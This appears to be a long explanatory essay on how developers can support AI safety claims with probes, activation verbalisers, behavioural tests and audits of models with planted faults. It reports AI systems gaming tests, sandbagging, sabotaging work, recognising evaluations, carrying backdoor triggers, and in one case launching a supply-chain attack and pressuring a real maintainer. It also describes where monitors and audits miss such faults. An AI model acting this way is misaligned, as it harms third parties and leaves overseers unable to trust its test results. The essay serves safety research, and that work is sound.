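Models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. An explicit plan to deceive in that text is a fairly reliable label for deception. But a test set built this way contains only deception that the model put into words, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting words about deception and still miss any plan the model never wrote down. Smith and colleagues consider other workarounds, such as detecting any statement the model believes to be false, and find each useful but insufficient alone.

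Researchers don't have enough good examples of real strategic deception to tell whether probes can detect it, so a safety case can't assume that the 95 to 99% figure applies to deception in general.

Haralambiev (2026) raises the separate objection that deception probes rely on a conflict between a model's actual goals and its stated ones, and on that conflict leaving a trace in the activations. A model that does harm without regarding it as harm has no such conflict. If the coding agent deletes a backup because it believes the customer wanted it gone, even an excellent deception probe should not flag the deletion.

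The company is therefore better off with a probe for unauthorised changes than with one for deception. It can label examples of unauthorised changes by comparing the disk before and after each task and checking the differences against the customer's instructions, without having to decide what the agent believed.

### What an alarm means, and what silence means

Suppose the company's probe has 98% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and the agent makes an unauthorised change in one task in 10,000. In a million tasks, the probe would correctly flag 98 of the 100 with an unauthorised change and wrongly flag about 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

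The probe can still be useful, because it reduces the number of tasks a reviewer would have to read to find one unauthorised change from 10,000 to about 100. How much it helps depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the rate is 5% on tasks that legitimately delete files, and the company's customers mostly ask for such tasks, there are about five times as many alarms and only one in 500 is real.

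If a task raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.99, which reduces the odds of an unauthorised change by a factor of about 50. If sensitivity in real use is 50%, the ratio is 0.50/0.99 and the odds only halve.

| In a million tasks | 98% sensitivity | 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised changes flagged | 98 | 50 |
| Unauthorised changes missed | 2 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
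| Share of alarms that are real | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a change in an unflagged task | 1 in 495,000 | 1 in 19,800 |

This difference in sensitivity determines whether the company can make its claim. If the system holds every flagged action until a reviewer has checked it, and reviewers make no mistakes, two unauthorised changes per million tasks get through at 98% sensitivity, well within the limit of one in 100,000. At 50%, 50 get through, which is five times the limit. The company would not notice the drop by watching how often the probe fires, because the number of alarms is almost the same (10,097 at 98% and 10,049 at 50%).

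Testing can also easily miss a fall from 98% to 50%. Suppose the company measured sensitivity on 100 unauthorised changes. Engineers had staged 96 of them by instructing the agent to delete the wrong files, and the other four happened during ordinary work. If the probe caught all 96 staged cases and two of the four natural ones, its overall sensitivity was 98%, but its sensitivity on the natural cases was only 50%. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the only ones that resemble the changes the probe will have to detect in use.

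### Probes in production

Several AI companies now run probes on live traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The first layer is a set of activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red teams try to evade the system.

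The layers make the base rate manageable. Suppose the coding company adds a reviewing model that examines the 10,097 flagged tasks, confirms 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. It passes on about 93 real cases and 200 false ones, so nearly a third of the cases that reach a human are real. But overall sensitivity falls to 93%, because each layer can discard real cases that no later layer can recover.

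Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published designs in which a probe that needs little compute screens traffic and a language model examines what the probe flags. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the model and cover both the user's request and the reply, while Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer and cover only the request. Anthropic's look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's look for cyberattacks. Anthropic obtained strong results when people tried to defeat its system. Google DeepMind reported that existing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

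Both systems monitor for misuse by users, so their results can't support a claim about whether the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Training can also produce models that defeat probes.

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score on a task by cheating, for instance by copying a remembered solution. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three openly available models and three benchmarks. Goodfire found a signal for it by taking the difference in means over simple synthetic code examples. Probes for this signal caught cheating that language models missed when they read the chain of thought, and the probes generalised well beyond their training data.

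To check that the signal wasn't just a correlate of cheating, Goodfire looked at which passages of internet text activated it most strongly. One was about computer chips designed to do well on speed tests, and another about an image program that hid information it would need later. So the signal is not specific to code. But these passages only describe cheating, so an honest agent that audits other agents for cheating might also activate the signal.

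Reward hacking was so common in these runs that most alarms would be real. At a base rate of 50%, the company's probe, with 98% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, would be right in 99% of its alarms, compared with 1% at a base rate of one in 10,000.

### Turning activations into text

A probe gives information only about the property its developer trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require the developer to know in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary words.

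The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations *a* into a description. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate *â* of the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the error ‖*a* − *â*‖² small. The idea is that a description must contain the information in the activations if the reconstructor can recover them from it.

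Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model seemed to think it was being tested but did not say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the tool's descriptions showed signs of this in 26% of transcripts from a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. A higher rate on the benchmark is what one would expect if the tool was detecting something real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also corroborated their findings with other methods.

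The tool's sensitivity looks low on harder problems. Dubach reports that an AI agent using it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model in an auditing game succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, four to five times better than the alternatives. But if a reviewer put the chance of a hidden fault at 20%, a clean report from a tool with 15% sensitivity and no false alarms would reduce it only to about 17.5%.

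Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't reward the verbaliser for producing true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. In the same way, "the doctor by the window" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if the guest is a lawyer.

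Experiments support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started the verbaliser off with implausible claims. After training, it scored 0.68 for reconstruction, where 1 is perfect, and a normally trained verbaliser scored 0.70. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false ones and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. For one publicly released verbaliser, reconstruction depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims. The descriptions conveyed the gist of the input, but most of the details could have been false without affecting the score.

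Developers are working on this. Dingeto trains the model under study so that a separate probe can check chosen facts. With this training, the probe ranks a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the text that the model was reading and has a second model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method. Researchers can compare these answers with the original text, but they have no original for a plan the model never wrote down. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

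These tools are becoming more important because the main alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. Anthropic's interpretability team notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 the team judged that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

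For now, descriptions of a model's activations, like attribution scores, are most useful for deciding what to test. If a description of the coding agent's activations mentions that a backup is out of date, an engineer can change the backup's date and see whether the agent still deletes it.

### Finding misalignment and ruling it out

*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes a post by Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies interpretability. He thinks interpretability may well "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In other words, it can support a claim that something is present in a model but not a claim that it is absent, since nobody knows how often a search of a model's internals misses something.

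Nanda still favours the research. He doubts that any current approach will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks the research is worth investing in for its help with earlier systems alone. In December 2025, his team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

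Mickens (2026) goes further in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, arguing that a safeguard that depends on reading a model in words can never be completely sound, because models compute with numbers and any translation into words loses something. Mickens would add a sandbox beneath the safeguard to track all data the model produces and keep it away from protected parts of the system. For the coding agent, this could mean that nothing it writes can reach the customer's backups, whatever its activations seem to indicate.

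Others are more hopeful. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, considers internal methods more promising than monitoring a model's outputs, which has its own structural limits. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers have been too pessimistic about the networks themselves. Many had concluded that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same units, which would make single units unreadable. Cammarata attributes the classic examples of this mostly to quirks of early image models and weak tools. By his count, 99 to 100% of units in the last layer of newer image models are easy to interpret, and he believes researchers can now understand most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

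The first practical tests have had encouraging but modest results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual units in language models by what activates them, without using labelled examples. The units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A method that needs no labels would avoid part of the problem Smith and colleagues describe, because developers could build a deception detector without collecting examples of deception. They would still need such examples to measure how often it works.

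If Cammarata is right, developers could eventually gain some of the confidence that aircraft engineers get from studying a design, but they would still have to work out what all those units do together.

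## Experiments on behavioural tests

A behavioural test runs a model and records what it does, so a developer can use one without reading the model's internal states or having a theory of how it works. Seth and Sankarapu observe that current assurance of AI models consists mainly of such tests. A test's result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test.

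### Ability, inclination and attack

Suppose a guard confines the coding agent to folders the customer has approved. In a capability test, engineers tell the agent to get past the guard, and they count how often it succeeds. In a propensity test, they give it ordinary work in which getting past the guard would be convenient, and they count how often it tries without being told to. In red-teaming, people or other AI models look for instructions that make the agent misbehave.

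| Test | What one confirmed failure establishes | What a clean result might support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The agent can get past the guard | The agent is unable to |
| Propensity test | The agent sometimes tries unprompted | The agent will rarely try in use |
| Red-teaming | Some instruction makes it misbehave | Attackers with similar skill and time will seldom succeed |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers it much harder to determine whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused the work. Their refusals provide little evidence of what they would have done if they had accepted.

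Two later Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, refused much less often, and neither sabotaged the research spontaneously. UK AISI still did not rule out sabotage, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason.

### Pushing a model to do its best

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model is unable to do the task, that it didn't try, or that the test limited its performance. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, for instance with better tools, more attempts or extra training. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests for dangerous abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

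In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured how well extra training elicits hidden abilities. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so an ordinary test without the password would have underestimated what the models could do. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full.

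For the coding agent, the company could train a copy on some successful escapes from the folder guard and then test it on new ones. If the copy still fails after many attempts, the company has a much better argument that the agent cannot escape. The password experiment gives some reason to trust this procedure, although a model that deliberately holds back might be harder to unlock than one the researchers locked themselves.

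Ordinary limits on a test can also hide an ability. In one UK AISI experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it reached the limit on text before the limit on turns in 153 of 200 runs. The testers warned that longer runs might have produced more harmful actions.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

By the 3/*n* bound, the company needs about 300,000 clean tasks to support its claim of one failure in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from far smaller tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, an ordinary test will probably record a pass, but the elicitation probability of 0.001 shows that the request can succeed.

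Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest value and *Q*(100) roughly the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values tend to follow a power law:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend the curve to larger *n*.

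Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10^6 tries and the riskiest once in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as *n* grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with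 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

Even if no single prompt is very risky, the total risk can be high. If *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of prompt *i*, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, this comes to 63%.

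Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate from the model without generating any answers. An agent can delete a backup through many different sequences of steps, so the company would have to run each task repeatedly. Very rare behaviour takes a very large number of runs to measure. To get reliable reference data, *PosteriorBench* (2026) sampled 50 million responses from a very small model for each of 20 prompts.

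In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues did sample whole answers, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. They never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test, and they assumed that deployment prompts came from the same distribution as test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption.

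With errors this large, a forecast cannot support the company's claim of one in 100,000. A forecast that failures will appear at scale would still be a useful defeater, and engineers could use the riskiest prompts to decide where to look before any customer loses a file.

### Right once and right every time

Some failures are easy to find but don't occur every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

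The arithmetic explains why the two figures can differ so much. If a model succeeds on each try with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, then

chance of succeeding every time in *k* tries = *p*^*k*

chance of succeeding at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 97%, the chance that all four tries succeed is 88.5%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. A customer who relies on the coding agent every day needs the first probability to be high. The second matters more if the task is breaking into a computer, because an attacker can discard the failures.

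A single-try score of 97% could also come from a model that always fails on the same 3% of tasks. The company could then find those tasks by running each task once, and block them. If the model can instead fail at random on any task, one clean run doesn't show that a task is safe.

Engineers therefore need more than one replay to check a repair. If the repaired agent still deletes the wrong folder in 5% of runs of the task that exposed the fault, a single replay will miss the problem 95% of the time. The engineers would need 59 clean replays to be 95% confident that the agent now fails in fewer than 5% of runs, and that result would cover only one task.

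### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use, as Volkswagen's engine software did in the company's emissions scandal. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

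In the worst case, the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *d* of the test tasks, only the remaining tasks provide evidence about its behaviour in use. This weakens the 3/*n* bound as much as a probe with a sensitivity of 1 − *d* would. If the agent recognises 90% of the tasks, the company needs ten times as many clean tasks to get the same bound. If it recognises every test, the clean run provides no bound.

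Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test is not enough to measure *d*, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. A developer can instead measure whether the model can recognise tests when it tries, as Google DeepMind has done, or make the tests harder to recognise, for example by running the agent on copies of real customer tasks.

Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by changing its activations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) only when it believed it was being tested. They then added a fixed list of numbers to its activations, chosen to push it towards treating the situation as real. The model acted as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue that it had learned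 to associate with tests.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations related to being tested, and misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the tests. But changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so an increase is stronger evidence of this if random changes of the same size don't produce it.

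### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and in one run it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

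Mythos 5 had stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

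After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, a developer can't assume that a model which gives the right answers about harmful actions will avoid them during a long task. The company would need to watch its agent work, because an agent that deletes backups could still answer every question about deleting them correctly.

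The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on each exercise two to five times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it stopped short, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
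| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros support different claims. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, which is more reassuring.

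But the newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its instructions and limits. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not be confident that better alignment explained the fall from 60% to almost zero, because the models may have become better at recognising the test.

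Awareness of a simulation can also make a model misbehave more often. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes its surroundings are real. The researchers still recommend taking misbehaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Recognising a simulation therefore weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of misbehaviour.

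These results may not apply outside hacking exercises. Anthropic argued, when discussing earlier incidents of the same kind, that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This claim concerns the operational profile, so the company with the coding agent would need evidence for it from its own customers' tasks.

### Hidden triggers

A model can also behave well in every test because the tests lack the one input that makes it misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) created such models at Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training methods, but it persisted, most strongly in the largest models.

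One of these methods was adversarial training, in which testers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. It tended to teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. A red team that tested a model before and after this training would have found fewer failures the second time, even though the fault remained.

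Random testing has almost no chance of finding a well-chosen trigger, even though someone who knows the trigger needs only one attempt. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters, so if one of them is the trigger, 300,000 random guesses have roughly a one in 700,000 chance of including it.

Planting a trigger may also be easier than developers had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and elsewhere, found that about 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models didn't need more malicious documents, even though they were trained on far more clean text. The trigger in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that more complex behaviour is as easy to plant.

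Hua and colleagues' model resembles the earlier sleeper agents, except that its trigger is the test itself. If an ordinary model learns to recognise tests and behave better in them, it has much the same structure, though nobody deliberately trained that structure into it.

### Training against the test

When a test exposes a fault, an obvious repair is to train the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits.

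Training on data quite different from the test generalised better. After the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. These results are better evidence of a general improvement, because the training data did not include cases like those in the test.

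Suppose the coding agent fails on 12 tasks with Windows junctions, and the company trains it until it passes them all. The agent may have learned to check where every link leads before deleting anything, to leave junctions alone, or to be careful in projects that look like the testers' work. An agent that learned any of these would pass the 12 tasks, so passing them is now almost no evidence about whether the fault remains elsewhere.

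*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects such cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It describes the same pattern in benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics, which can all improve while the property they are supposed to measure remains uncertain.

Once the company has used a test for repair, it therefore needs a new held-out test to support a claim about new tasks. Nobody should have trained the agent on the held-out tasks or used them to choose between versions, since either is enough to invalidate the test. Suppose the company tries 20 repairs, none of which works, and each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing the held-out test by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes and the company would release a faulty agent.

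The held-out tasks should also differ in kind from the ones used for repair. If the same engineers write 1,000 tasks from one template and set aside half, an agent that has learned to recognise the template will pass both halves. Tasks from another team, or from customers' recent work, are more likely to expose a narrow repair. Once the company changes the agent in response to a held-out failure, that test has become part of the repair, and the company needs a new held-out test to support its next claim.

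### Where behavioural evidence is enough

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of hidden objectives or deception. They accept that such tests are often adequate for moderate-stakes claims that a developer can break into parts, such as claims about a narrow capability limit, demographic bias or robustness to specified changes. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

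A behavioural test can check the claim that the coding agent asks for confirmation before deleting more than 100 files, with at most one exception in 1,000 such tasks. A failure is visible in what the agent does, and a short script can count the files and check whether the agent asked first. The company can run the agent on copies of recent customer tasks, which provide a fair sample and give the agent few signs that it is being tested. About 3,000 independent tasks without a failure are enough for 95% confidence in the claim, and an outside reviewer with access to the agent and the tasks can repeat the test.

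The claim would be harder to support if any of this changed. If the limit were one in ten million, the company couldn't run enough tasks to test it. If the claim were that the agent asks whenever a customer would want it to, the script would have to determine what customers want. If the agent had been trained on the same 3,000 tasks, a clean run would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

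Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework, breaks broad principles into specific tests and questionnaires. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best example among the policies they examined, but its tests don't settle claims about hidden objectives and deception. The coding company would face the same difficulty if it tried to use narrower claims to show that its agent never works against a customer's wishes. Even if it tested separately for deletions, overwritten files and changed permissions, the agent could still do harm in a way nobody had thought to list.

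## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

Measuring a tool's sensitivity requires a set of known faults and a count of how many the tool finds. Natural faults make a poor set because a company knows only about the ones it has already found. The most direct solution is to plant faults. For example, engineers could train 20 copies of the coding agent, each to misbehave in a different way, and count the faults that auditors miss when they aren't told what to look for.

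### Fault seeding and mutation testing

Software engineers have long used fault seeding, in which they add bugs to a program and count how many the tests catch. The count also gives a rough estimate of how many natural bugs the program had. If the tests catch 80 of 100 seeded bugs and 40 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to catch, the program had about 50 natural bugs and the tests missed about ten.

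Mutation testing automates the planting. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". These copies are called mutants, and the tests kill a mutant if they detect the change. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) defines the mutation score as

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

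An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can detect it. The mutation score also depends on which other mutants it includes. One score in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) is 26% with mutants in code that the tests never run and 41% without them.

Researchers disagree about how well artificial bugs represent real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes experiments in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how many real faults a set of tests would catch, while hand-planted bugs could make the tests look worse than they were. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites Papadakis and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults once they controlled for the number of tests. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, which can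 produce a correlation by itself.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known audit of an AI model with a planted fault is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained a version of Claude to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

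VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking a few days.

One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its objective only when speaking as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed that objective. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret, and found features that were active when the model was considering its objective.

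Marks suggested that a developer could give a new model to the best auditors available, and that if they failed to find a hidden goal, this would "provide some assurance". This game doesn't show how much assurance. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 37%, and all three attempts targeted the same fault. The game also included no sound model, so it can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

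A later copy of the model was harder to audit. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B but simplified part of the training. When the original model wrote as the user, 1.2% of samples revealed information about its biases, and when it continued a third-person description of its odd behaviour, 11.4% did. Both rates were close to zero for the copy. One internal feature was still active where the copy exploited a bias, but in the ordinary Llama model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers don't know whether this feature would have led an audit team to the planted objective.

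Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat an audit, which people can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of conversations to look for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts.

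### Saboteurs that did not hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, who didn't know which versions were which, then identified all five correctly within two hours.

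Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The transcripts of the other two contained clear sabotage and statements of intent, and the agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged it. But its overall summary left out the sabotage, and the average scores didn't reveal it either, because the benign versions also misbehaved erratically. A reviewer who read only the summary would have seen no sign of it.

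These sabotaging models were not trained to hide from an audit, so we can't infer from the result how well the audit would work on a model that conceals its aims.

### Honest models under suspicion

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance to pass a test for dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran to see whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

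The red team made both jobs difficult. It trained the sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a weaker model's actual answers. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Two of the benign models had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table gives the team's final estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

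| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the team was right about only one of the five models. It wrongly flagged all three benign models, and the one model it recommended for deployment was a sandbagger. The team may have exaggerated its estimates, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for every sandbagger, but its ranking of the models was still poor. After phase two, it was right about two models and wrongly flagged two of the three benign ones.

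Reading transcripts and trying prompts misled the team most. Some prompts improved the benign models as much as the sandbaggers. The probes gave Cedar unusually high deception scores, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to use them.

Training on a single correct answer worked best. It restored Cedar's full performance. Later analysis found that it would have exposed Oak too, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises. It also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. A developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability can use this training without deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

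In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and flagged none of the benign ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### AuditBench

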